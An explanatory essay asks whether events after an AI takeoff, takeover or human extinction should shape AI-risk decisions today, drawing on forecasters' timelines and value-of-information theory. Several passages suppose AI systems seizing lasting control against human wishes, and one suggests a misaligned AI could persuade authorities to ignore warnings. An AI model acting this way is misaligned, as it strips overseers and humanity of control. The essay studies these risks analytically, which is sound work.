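# Does what happens after an AI takeoff or human extinction matter for decisions about AI risk today?

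## Where the question comes from and what its terms mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Much of the work on AI risk concerns the years before a takeoff and the takeoff itself, including how soon it might come, whether developers can keep control of their systems, and what rules governments should set. Some writers look further ahead, to how fast automated factories could multiply, whether people would survive if AI systems seized control, and what those systems would build afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether these later events matter for decisions about AI risk today. Sceptics argue that by then nobody now working on AI risk could do much to change what happens, so the details make no difference to present choices. Others reply that some present choices depend on the details, or that working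 through them exposes mistakes about nearer events.

### The 2023 dialogue

A comment thread from 2023 contains a short statement of the sceptical view. On 10 November of that year, LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk, published "AI Timelines", a written conversation among three forecasters. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, had invited them because each had spent at least hundreds of hours studying when AI would transform the world, and they still disagreed widely. The forecasters were Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. At the time, Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo at the AI company OpenAI, and Erdil at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

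The participants gave probability distributions for when two events would happen. The first was AI becoming able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, meaning he thought this was as likely as not to happen within 4 years. Cotra's median was 13 years and Erdil's was 40. The second event was energy use rising to 1,000 times its level at the time. A later commenter read the medians for this event as 2031 for Kokotajlo and 2177 for Erdil.

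An AI system needs only computers to do a remote job. Multiplying energy use by a thousand takes about ten doublings, and each of them means more power plants, mines and factories. Kokotajlo's two medians are about 4 years apart, Erdil's more than a century. (The distance between two medians is not quite a forecast of the wait between two events, but it is close enough to show how differently the two men pictured the aftermath.)

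Kokotajlo and Cotra both estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system that could do the work, then asked when developers would have that much. They treated better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Erdil gave such models a good deal of weight, but he thought they probably left out important considerations and had too little evidence behind them for such extraordinary predictions. Kokotajlo later described a dinner at which he and Erdil looked for a test that would come sooner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, wanted to run experiments that he could not run without engineers. He expected AI assistants to stand in for the engineers within 4 years. By his account, Erdil thought this would probably not happen within 15.

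Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, wrote under the dialogue that he had supposed a fast takeoff, the death of all humans and 99% automation would come at around the same time, probably in that order, with huge advances in technology and energy use soon after. He asked Kokotajlo, "What takes 4 years?" He added in parentheses that he did not consider what happens after a fast takeoff, or after everyone has died, to be "decision-relevant". He allowed, however, that clearing up his confusion about this part of Kokotajlo's model might "illuminate other confusions too".

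A fact or forecast is decision-relevant if learning it could change which available option is best. Stein-Perlman's claim was therefore about whether knowing more about the later period would change decisions, not about whether that period matters morally or whether extinction would be a catastrophe. Someone can care enormously about preventing human extinction and still see no point in asking how many power plants the machines would build in the following decade. He hedged the claim and offered no argument for it.

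His concession is larger than its tone suggests, because if studying the later period corrects a belief about an earlier one, and someone's choice depends on that belief, then studying the later period has helped with the choice after all. The exchange itself had some of this effect, since Kokotajlo called the question a good catch and, in his answer, distinguished the tasks AI could automate from those it would actually have taken over by then.

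### Takeoff, takeover, extinction and the point of no return

Stein-Perlman's parenthesis refers to the part after fast takeoff *or* after all humans die. These two events happen at nearly the same time in the scenario he had in mind, but they don't have to.

*Takeoff* describes what AI systems can do and leaves open who controls them. A fast takeoff takes months or less. Forecasters who want dates need more precise endpoints, and the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo now leads, defines two. The "Automated Coder" milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group treats takeoff as the period from Automated Coder through Top-Expert-Dominating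 AI to superintelligence.

Nobody knows how long that stretch would last. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead updated their model to include the training that developers need to do before a software improvement takes effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Halstead suspected that the model still left out some delays, so he gave each simulated takeoff a one-in-four chance of having a six-month minimum length. He also thought that takeoffs of five years or more would look quite unlikely once the model accounted for AI speeding up hardware research. The fast takeoff in Stein-Perlman's comment is thus one possibility among several. A takeoff in ability also differs from an *industrial explosion*, in which physical growth accelerates as automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. The thousandfold rise in energy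 use is part of the industrial explosion, which could come years after the takeoff.

*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. *Extinction* means the death of all humans, whether or not AI systems or other beings survive. The *point of no return* is the moment after which the people now trying to reduce AI risk can no longer do much to affect the outcome. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), places it a little later, when "for practical purposes human decisions can no longer change how things play out". The two definitions give different dates if, for example, a government or the head of an AI company can still steer events after everyone else has lost the ability to. Mowshowitz expects people to lose control gradually, not at a single moment when somebody presses a button, and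 he dates this loss separately from visible takeover and from death.

Loose wording causes confusion here. In November 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he feared humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reproduces some of the replies. One poster asked what would follow if people had already lost control three months earlier, and what others meant by "no longer in control". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something milder, such as a gradual loss of human influence.

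An AI takeover can happen without human extinction. For example, AI systems might run the armies, the power grid and the factories, with people unable to take back control, while several billion people go on living. The point of no return would have passed, and whether the survivors lived well or badly would depend on the AI systems' goals.

Suppose that an engineered pandemic kills everyone while data centres still rely on human crews to repair power lines and make replacement chips. The machines run for a while and stop. No AI system holds lasting control of anything, and energy use collapses. Whether extinction would look like this depends on when AI can do without people. Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposed that ability as a milestone, which would be reached when an AI population could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely with no humans. She thought it plausible within 5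 to 10 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, her joint interview with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she treats self-sufficiency as nearly imminent, while he thinks that it might never come. If it never does, AI would stop working after people died out, and the industrial growth that Kokotajlo forecast could not follow extinction.

A takeoff can also happen with people in charge. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave their scenario *AI 2027* two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and added the slowdown to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. If people keep control through a takeoff, they will still have many decisions to make afterwards, including how fast industry should grow. Such a takeoff might still be a point of no return for today's safety researchers, if control ends up with a small group that does not listen to them. A takeover can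 also happen without a fast takeoff. People could hand one function after another to AI systems over decades and discover late that they cannot take those functions back.

### How the forecasts have moved since 2023

The medians of 4, 13 and 40 years are now out of date. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. He and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. At the time, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level general AI, though their medians were somewhat later. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group shortened its forecasts slightly again. Its members judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

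A larger shift came in November 2026, after METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating research at the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), reported METR's main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR was right, this AI-driven speed-up put AI progress 5 months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their new forecasts concern a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously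 given even odds that this would arrive before 2029. All the co-authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

They describe how fast things could go without a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they want somebody to step in. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

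Cotra's timelines have also shortened. In a later comment on the 2023 dialogue, she said that AI performance on tasks of a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected, although people outside programming were using AI agents less than she had predicted. She published her probabilities for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. According to an automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, she gave 10% to near-full automation of AI research, 5% to AI that outperforms top human experts, 2.5% to self-sufficient AI and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control. The last two figures fit the distinctions above, since she thought self-sufficient AI five times as likely that year as an unrecoverable loss of control. Cotra now works at METR. After METR's November report, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration"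 in its own safety policy, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The writer Ramez Naam raises doubts similar to Erdil's from 2023. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, and that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI show much weaker performance on messy real work. He finds that between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would predict. His evidence does not directly contradict METR's, because METR studied only Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparably detailed figures. It is still unclear which company's experience is typical, and therefore how many years are left before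 a takeoff. The number of years affects how long people have to act, but it does not settle whether they need a picture of what comes afterwards.

### Influence, choice and insight

The question of whether the later period matters today could mean any of three things, which can have different answers: whether people can influence that period now, whether knowing more about it would change any choice they face, or whether thinking about it improves their beliefs about something else.

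Knowledge about the future is not always useful to people who can influence it. A researcher who helps prevent a takeover changes everything that comes after. But if prevention is her best course whether the machines would have multiplied energy use a thousandfold in 4 years or in 150, learning the true figure would not change her plans. Knowledge can also be useful when it is about things we cannot influence. A sailor checks the tide table before leaving harbour even though he cannot change the tide. Similarly, a forecast of a world that nobody today can influence might matter for a decision whose value depends on that world.

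Stein-Perlman could believe that no one can affect the years after extinction and that they are irrelevant to every choice, and still have good reason to ask Kokotajlo about them for insight into other matters, because a strange answer about 2031 might reveal a strange assumption about 2027.

Given these distinctions, a defender of his remark must show both that nobody can steer the world after a takeover and that no forecast of that world would change a decision somebody has to make now. Showing the first would answer only the question about influence.

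## When knowing something can change a choice

In decision theory, the *value of information* is how much better the results of a choice would be, on average, if the decision-maker learned the answer to a question before choosing instead of choosing now. It is zero when she would choose the same option now as she would after learning any of the possible answers.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which uses the value of information to analyse AI systems, credits the first definition of the concept to Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, in "Information Value Theory" (1966). Raiffa and Schlaifer had already published formulas for it in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), where they worked out the mathematics for business problems such as whether to accept a shipment of parts when some may be defective. They thought it more likely than not that any given formula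 in their book was already in print somewhere.

### The formula

Suppose that a decision-maker is about to receive a *signal*, which may be an exact answer or only a forecast. For each signal she might receive, she works out which option would then look best and how good its results would be on average. She averages these figures, weighting each by how likely the signal seems now. Then she subtracts the value of the option that looks best without any signal. In symbols:

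VOI = Eₛ[ maxₐ E(u | a, s) ] − maxₐ E(u | a)

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a signal, *u* measures how good the outcome is, and E is an average weighted by probability. In the first term she picks the best option after seeing the signal, and in the second she has to pick one option for all cases.

Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* illustrates this with an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going out unprotected costs $50 on average. Suppose an umbrella costs $20 and keeps the suit dry. Without a forecast, the suit's owner does best to buy one. With a perfect forecast, she would buy one only if rain was coming, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. All of that value comes from the 90% chance of a dry forecast, which saves her $20. A forecast of rain saves her nothing, because she would have bought the umbrella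 anyway. If she already owns an umbrella and doesn't mind carrying it, the forecast is worth nothing, even though the rain is just as likely and the suit just as expensive.

Information cannot have negative value for someone deciding alone, since she can ignore it. But it can do harm when other people also receive it. For example, a forecast that whoever builds advanced AI first will outgrow everyone else might help a government plan, but it might also persuade its rivals to race to build it.

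Being very uncertain about something does not by itself make it worth investigating. In a standard example from decision analysis, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and its rivals' lowest bid is equally likely to be anything from zero to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, for an average profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise that average by only about $10,000. Learning the rivals' lowest bid would raise it by about $281,000, because the company could then bid just low enough to win. That is 27 times as much, though the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. Learning both figures would add about $302,000, slightly more than the two separate gains combined. A fact about the world after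 a takeoff could likewise be worth little alone and more in combination with another.

### Influence and information

A weather forecast, like the sailor's tide table, is useful to people who cannot change what it predicts. Decision analysts separately measure the *value of control*, which is how much someone would gain by setting a fact instead of learning it. *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa, 2013) relates this to the value of perfect information. Both depend on how well the decision-maker could do in each possible state of the world if she knew which state she was in. The value of perfect information depends on the average of these results, and the value of control depends on the best of them. Someone who could choose the weather would choose a dry day and spend nothing, so control would be worth $20 to her, compared with $18 for the forecast.

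Being able to influence something can make it harder to learn about in advance. As *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) points out, nobody can observe the result of a decision before making it. For the same reason, Everitt and colleagues define the value of information only for facts that the decision does not affect. Someone funding work to prevent AI takeover could not find out beforehand whether a takeover will happen, because her grant changes the probability. She might still learn how bad a takeover would be. If her grant would also change which AI systems took over, she would need to know how bad a takeover would be both with and without the grant.

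If nobody alive today can affect what happens after a takeover, this difficulty does not arise. The standard definition then applies to that period as it does to anything else we can't affect, such as tomorrow's weather.

### Three ways a later event can enter a choice

Raiffa and Schlaifer begin their analysis of a decision by listing its basic data, including the available options, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a number for how good each result would be. A later event can therefore matter to a present choice by changing how good the results would be, how probable earlier events are, or which options exist.

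Preventing an event is worth more if worse things would follow it. Removing a percentage point of AI takeover risk is worth as much as removing a point of extinction risk if a takeover would destroy everything of value, but less if much of value would remain, for example because people would survive.

Learning about later events can change the probabilities we assign to earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster studies how fast robots could build more factories and concludes that shortages of skilled labour and materials would hold them back for decades. Some of those shortages might also slow construction of the data centres needed for a takeoff, so she would have reason to forecast a later takeoff too. Stein-Perlman's concession describes this kind of inference. People's expectations about later events can also change earlier ones, as when a government races to build AI because it expects the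 winner to dominate the economy afterwards.

Knowing what would happen after a takeover or disaster can change which options are worth considering. Building a refuge makes sense only if people could live in it after the disaster. An agreement to share the wealth from an industrial explosion works only if the explosion happens and there are people who could enforce the agreement. This effect is easy to overlook because the formula compares only the options already on a list. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledged that drawing up the list is "necessarily a purely intuitive selection". If someone thinks only of options that would be sensible whatever happened after a takeover, learning more about that period will never change her choice.

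Showing that a fact is useless doesn't always require numbers. Everitt and colleagues draw decisions as diagrams in which arrows connect causes to effects. In one example, a hypothetical university predicts applicants' grades. An applicant's school affects her education and therefore her grades, while her gender is assumed to have no connection with them. Knowing her school can therefore improve the prediction, but knowing her gender cannot, whatever the other details are. The researchers proved that their test on such diagrams finds every fact that the arrows alone can show to be useless. Any other fact would be worth knowing under some set of numbers, though not necessarily the actual ones.

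The payoff from preventing a takeover depends directly on how bad the takeover would be, so no diagram of that choice could rule out that its badness matters. Someone who doubts that it matters has to argue from the sizes of the probabilities and payoffs, and from the options people actually have.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes. Programme P cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 18%. Programme D cuts the risk of a different disaster, an extinction that leaves nothing behind, by 1 percentage point. The loss from this extinction counts as 1 unit. The funder thinks a takeover would also lose 1 unit with probability 0.7, and only 0.2 units with probability 0.3. These figures are made up, and the example assumes that neither programme affects how bad a takeover would be.

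On average, a takeover loses 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 units. P lowers the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points, so it is worth 0.02 × 0.76 = 0.0152 units. D is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units. If the funder has to choose now, she should choose P.

| What the funder knows | Value of P | Value of D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover loses 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 | P |
| A takeover loses 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | D |
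| Only the probabilities | 0.0152 | 0.010 | P |

If she could learn the takeover loss before choosing, she would choose P if it was 1 and D if it was 0.2. Her expected value would rise to 0.7 × 0.020 + 0.3 × 0.010 = 0.017. The information is therefore worth 0.017 − 0.0152 = 0.0018, or about 12% of the expected value of choosing now.

Now suppose that D would cut the extinction risk by only 0.3 percentage points, so that it is worth 0.003. P is better even if a takeover loses only 0.2 units, because P is then still worth 0.004. The funder would choose P whatever she learned, so the information is worth nothing, even though she is as uncertain about a takeover as before and its consequences are just as important.

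Raiffa and Schlaifer's treatment of choices between two options explains the difference. They calculate a *breakeven value*, at which the options are equally good. In the original example, P and D tie if a takeover loses 0.5 units. Evidence that the loss is 0.6 instead of 1 would not change the choice, even though the gap might represent billions of lives. The value of further evidence depends on how likely the loss is to fall below 0.5, and how far below. In the version with the weaker D, the breakeven value is 0.15, and both losses that the funder considers possible are higher than that.

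So far we have assumed that the funder gets a perfect answer, but no study of the world after a takeover could give her one. Suppose a study will report either a large loss or a small one, and has a 75% chance of being right in either case. If it reports a small loss, the funder should still choose P, because there is a good chance that the report is wrong and a takeover would lose everything. The study can't change her choice, so it is worth nothing. At 80% accuracy, a report of a small loss would be just enough to change her choice to D, and the study would be worth 0.00004. At 90%, it would be worth 0.00092, about half as much as a perfect answer. Weak evidence about a fact that matters to a decision can therefore be worthless. This gives sceptics a reason to doubt that research on the distant future is useful, even if they accept that a true answer would matter.

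Information can also regain its value when someone thinks of another option. It was worth nothing in the version with the weaker D, but suppose the funder could also choose a programme R that would make a mild takeover less bad. R would do nothing if a takeover lost 1 unit, but it would reduce a loss of 0.2 to 0.15. With a 20% risk of takeover, R is worth 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 in the mild case and 0.003 on average. A funder choosing now would still choose P, which is worth 0.0152. If she learned that a takeover would be mild, she would switch to R, so the information would again be worth 0.0018.

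Her values matter as well. If she believed that any permanent loss of human control is as bad as extinction, she would enter a loss of 1 in both cases, and nothing she learned about life after a takeover would make her switch from P. Another funder with the same budget and factual beliefs but different values might find the question well worth asking. The claim that what happens after a takeover is not decision-relevant is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the options and what the decision-maker cares about. Testing it means going through real choices one at a time, and the most useful are those in which the best options are close in value.

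### The cost of finding out

Research uses money and time that could have gone to the programmes themselves. Raiffa and Schlaifer define the *net gain* from an investigation as the value of the information minus the cost of getting it. Both must be measured in the same unit, which need not be money. In their example, a clinic director is deciding whether to adopt a new drug. She can measure the value of a trial by how many more patients she will eventually cure, and its cost by how many fewer she cures among the patients in the trial.

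The funder can make a similar calculation by measuring how much risk reduction she gives up to fund research. Suppose that a perfect study of the takeover loss would use a tenth of her budget and reduce the effect of whichever programme she chose by a tenth. She would end up with 0.9 × 0.017 = 0.0153, barely more than the 0.0152 she could get by funding P immediately. She should not spend more than about 10.6% of her budget even on a perfect answer. For the study with 80% accuracy, the limit is about a quarter of 1%. Delay also lowers the value of research, since an answer that arrives after P can no longer reduce the risk is worth nothing for this choice.

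Calculating the value of a perfect answer is often easier than predicting what a particular study would find. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend starting there, because no investigation could be worth more than a perfect answer. Comparing these upper limits also helps to decide between research questions. In *A Value for Information*, a paper on intelligence about strategic forces that the CIA released in 1996, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or the exact number of missile interceptors. He wanted a method for answering such questions because the answers affected which intelligence systems to buy and how to use them. Someone studying AI risk could similarly compare the value of knowing what the world would be like after a takeover with the value of answering nearer questions, such as when a takeoff will begin.

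### How much to spend and what to spend it on

The P and D example is about what to spend a fixed budget on. Deciding how large the budget should be is a different problem, and a fact can matter for one without mattering for the other. Raiffa and Schlaifer analyse the two kinds of problem separately. A manufacturer choosing between two production processes loses nothing from a mistaken estimate unless it leads him to choose the wrong one. But a shopkeeper deciding how many units to stock loses money from almost any mistake about demand, because he ends up with too many or too few.

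Suppose the funder can also use her money for causes unrelated to AI or extinction, and that quadrupling the budget for P would double the reduction in risk. The best budget for P then rises with the square of the takeover loss. If she learned that a takeover would lose 0.2 units instead of 1, she should spend only a twenty-fifth as much on P. So even in the version where P always beats D, knowing the size of the takeover loss can still help her decide how much to give, though it doesn't help her choose between the programmes.

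Some facts about the future change the value of both programmes by the same factor. Suppose the funder learns that a surviving civilisation would grow ten times larger than she had assumed, and she thinks this means ten times as much is at stake in both disasters. P and D then each become ten times as valuable. P is still better than D by the same ratio, but both now compare better with her other causes. The share of the future that a takeover would destroy affects only the value of P, so learning that share can put D ahead of P.

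Forecasts of growth after takeoff may affect how a philanthropist divides money between AI risk and global health, but not which project a researcher already committed to a career in AI safety chooses next. They would affect the researcher's choice if they changed the relative value of her projects, for instance by showing that one of them depended on a mistaken forecast of when takeoff will come.

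## The argument that what comes later cannot matter now

A sceptic could defend Stein-Perlman's remark with three premises:

1. After the point of no return, nobody now alive can steer events.
2. Present choices therefore matter only through whether, when and how the world reaches that point.
3. We already know well enough which outcomes at that point are better.

If all three claims are true, no detail of what happens after an AI takeoff or human extinction could change a decision today. People would already know which outcomes to aim for and could do nothing about the rest.

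The first two premises do not lead to this conclusion on their own. A passenger can't steer a train after the doors close, so she can affect where she ends up only by choosing which train to board. To make that choice, she still has to know where the trains are going. The argument works only if she already knows this, which the third premise adds.

Even knowing the order of the outcomes may not be enough. Suppose the world could reach the point of no return in one of three conditions, and everyone agrees on their order. People keeping control is best and counts as 1. Extinction is worst and counts as 0. A takeover that people survive is somewhere in between, at *x*. Two policies lead to these outcomes with different (made-up) probabilities:

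| | People keep control | AI takes control, people survive | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Policy B | 45% | 30% | 25% |

Policy A is worth 0.50 + 0.10*x* and policy B is worth 0.45 + 0.30*x*, so B is better if *x* is more than 0.25. Someone who is sure how the outcomes rank, but has no idea whether *x* is 0.1 or 0.5, doesn't know which policy to choose. If only two outcomes were possible, the ranking would be enough to choose a policy, because the best policy would be the one that made the better outcome more likely. People who think of AI risk as having only two outcomes, doom or no doom, will therefore find the third premise easy to accept.

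### When people lose their influence

Much of the support for the first premise comes from Kokotajlo. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), he argued that people planning their careers should care about the date when they lose the ability to reduce AI risk, which could come years before any AI system holds political power. In one of his examples, a company still keeps its superhuman system isolated, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and rivals will soon release their own. In another, weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition makes slowing down impossible. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had likewise advised focusing on "the time when you can do something about it".

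The premise is close to true by definition, but different people lose their influence at different times. One critic of the post compared the problem to stopping a falling ball with a net, where the moment it becomes too late depends on how strong the net is. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had defined the point relative to a particular group and its current influence. A government that can shut down data centres may therefore have years longer than a researcher who can only publish. If the researcher's influence ends in 2028, she could still write advice in 2027 for a government that will act in 2030, and what she expects to happen in 2030 would affect the advice.

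The sceptic also has to show that the industrial explosion comes after the point of no return. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that it probably would. Faster growth in world output and an AI-caused point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but each requires certain abilities and some time for them to take effect, and Kokotajlo saw no reason to expect the two to coincide. To speed up the whole economy, AI systems would have to be cheaper than the workers they replaced, and companies would have to design new products, test them and build factories. But a single system might be enough to guide a political faction to power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI system with bad goals might not need power of its own if it could persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people who warned about it.

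Kokotajlo also gave a historical precedent. By 1700, European empires ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. He thought it was already too late for anyone else to do much about European dominance, yet world output was still growing at roughly its old pace, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a critic replied that growth was already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, but he thought most of his points still held.

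He acknowledged that the point of no return might come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it. When he later reviewed the post, he stood by it but reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, still expected growth to speed up first. Christiano reasoned that AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a substantially better one arrived. If Christiano is right, part of the industrial explosion will happen while people can still act, and the argument does not apply to that part.

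Whether rapid industrial growth comes before or after humans lose control may also depend on policy. Kokotajlo now promotes "AI 2040: Plan A", which Lawfare describes as a pathway to delaying superintelligence. If governments carried it out, they might have to decide long before any loss of control how quickly robots and power stations should multiply. A boom in robot production while governments could still halt AI projects would be strong evidence against using the first premise to dismiss industrial growth. So would evidence that AI systems would need human workers for years after a takeover, since those workers might keep some bargaining power.

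### How present choices reach the later world

A person's will can still affect her estate after she dies, when she can no longer influence it herself. The second premise allows for lasting effects like this, as long as they work through *how* the world reaches the point of no return. The premise's plausibility depends on what counts as part of "how".

If the condition of the world at that moment includes every detail, such as the goals of the AI systems, the laws in force and any refuges people have built, the premise is hard to deny. Present actions can affect the later world only through the world in between. But the third premise then requires us to know already which of an enormous number of possible conditions are better, including which goals we would prefer in an AI system that took over.

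If "how" covers only whether AI took over and whether people survived, it is much easier to believe that we can rank the outcomes, but the second premise becomes doubtful. Two takeovers on the same date might leave behind AI systems that treat the survivors very differently because their developers trained them differently. Evidence that goals instilled early in training survive later training would count against the premise on this reading, because it would show one way a present decision could still have effects after humans lose control. The sceptic has to use the same reading throughout the argument.

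Something beyond anyone's influence could also matter in a more surprising way. If a decision-maker maximises expected value, a fact that adds the same amount of value to every option makes no difference to her choice. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a different decision theory, based on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. In one of the paper's examples, a man called Methuselah can choose 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and a 90% chance of none. Considered alone, neither option dominates, because the certain option gives him a better chance of at least 100 years and the gamble gives him a better chance of more.

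Suppose, however, that his total also depends on events he can't affect, and that he is so uncertain about them that he could fall short of any target or pass it by almost any amount. The gamble adds 150 years on average and the certain option adds 100, so with enough uncertainty of the right kind, the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total. The paper concludes that what someone ought to do in a life-or-death situation can depend on her uncertainty about beings in distant galaxies whom she will never affect.

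The world after a takeover could matter to a present choice in the same way. This is unlikely to change the decisions of a funder who already maximises expected value, because an option that dominates another also has the higher expected value. It could change the decisions of someone who would otherwise prefer safe projects to long shots.

### Planning without a picture of the aftermath

The simplest support for the third premise is that people with very different moral views would prefer to come through a takeoff alive and in control. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed *nearcasting*, which means working out what to do on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. He proposed it because he worried that an action that would help under one theory of how AI will develop might do harm under another. Planning this way seems to require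 little more than the shared preference for surviving and staying in control.

In his scenario, an imaginary company, Magma, expects to be able to build such a system within about a year. It can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without a rival releasing something similar first. Planners ask how Magma could test its system for dangerous goals and when to deploy it. They can make progress on these questions without predicting how industry would grow over the following decade.

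Karnofsky gave several reasons for starting with a scenario close to the present. It is easier to picture in detail. If transformative AI does arrive soon, people will have little time to react, so thinking in advance will be especially useful. Planners could also repeat the exercise every few years and see how the recommended actions changed as the world did, which might teach them something about their own reasoning.

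Nearcasting shows that useful planning can begin without a theory of the aftermath, but such a theory might still change the plans. Karnofsky meant it as a starting point and expected the real transition to differ from the scenario, particularly by being less sudden. He also considered how serious the threat of a world run by misaligned AI is to be one of the crucial unanswered questions. The answer depends partly on how likely such a world is and partly on what it would be like.

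To defeat the third premise, a critic would need to find two options that people actually have, one of which is better than the other under some plausible accounts of the later world and worse under others. The ranking of policies A and B changes in this way, but only because their numbers are made up. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much value would remain after a takeover, so *x* is really in doubt, but that doesn't show that anyone faces a choice like the one between A and B.

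### The argument from unpredictability

Another reason for ignoring the later world is that nobody can predict it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he called its arrival "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Humans can solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world. Vinge expected superhuman minds to speed up the process again and create a world as different from ours as ours is from that of other animals. He thought science-fiction writers had already begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

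Vinge nevertheless made many guesses about what would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He thought that humans might die out, that some machines of roughly human intelligence would do menial work inside larger minds, and that superhuman beings would be able to copy and merge parts of themselves. He wrote that the people who create such beings have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" but, like someone starting an avalanche, may not know which nudge is right.

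His guesses also affected the research he recommended. He wanted computer scientists to do more work on tools that increase human intelligence, including teams of people and computers at chess tournaments. He had hoped this would be clearly safer than building independent machines, but he came to doubt it. He reasoned that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so an enhanced human might be more dangerous than a mind built from scratch. In 1993, then, Vinge was comparing research programmes by predicting how superhuman beings would behave, even though he believed existing models would fail.

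We can often predict something in general terms without knowing the details. Karnofsky pointed out that we can forecast a rise in average temperature over several decades, though we can't say whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks from now. Similarly, a planner might be able to learn whether people would probably survive a takeover without learning anything about the machines that would run the world.

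In other cases, the terms of a forecast stop making sense. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines a "diffusion gap" between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. In his Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that this gap will last less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it will last less than 10. He calls the 75% figure "irrelevant", because by then other changes will have made the concept of diffusion obsolete. That is a good reason to drop a badly framed question, but better questions about the same years could still be useful.

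Unpredictability is also a problem for the sceptic's own argument. If we can foresee nothing after the point of no return, it is hard to see how we could know which outcomes at that point are better, as the third premise requires. The sceptic could answer that losing control is bad in itself, whatever happens afterwards, but then her ranking rests on her values, and the argument no longer depends on the later world being unpredictable.

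### Cluelessness

Philosophers have studied a more general version of this problem. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. Helping her delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive, and those children then affect what happens later. These effects probably don't fade with time. We also can't expect them to cancel out, because the sum of many random steps tends to drift further from zero as steps are added. The unforeseen effects are therefore almost certainly larger than the benefit to the old lady, and nobody knows whether they will be good or bad.

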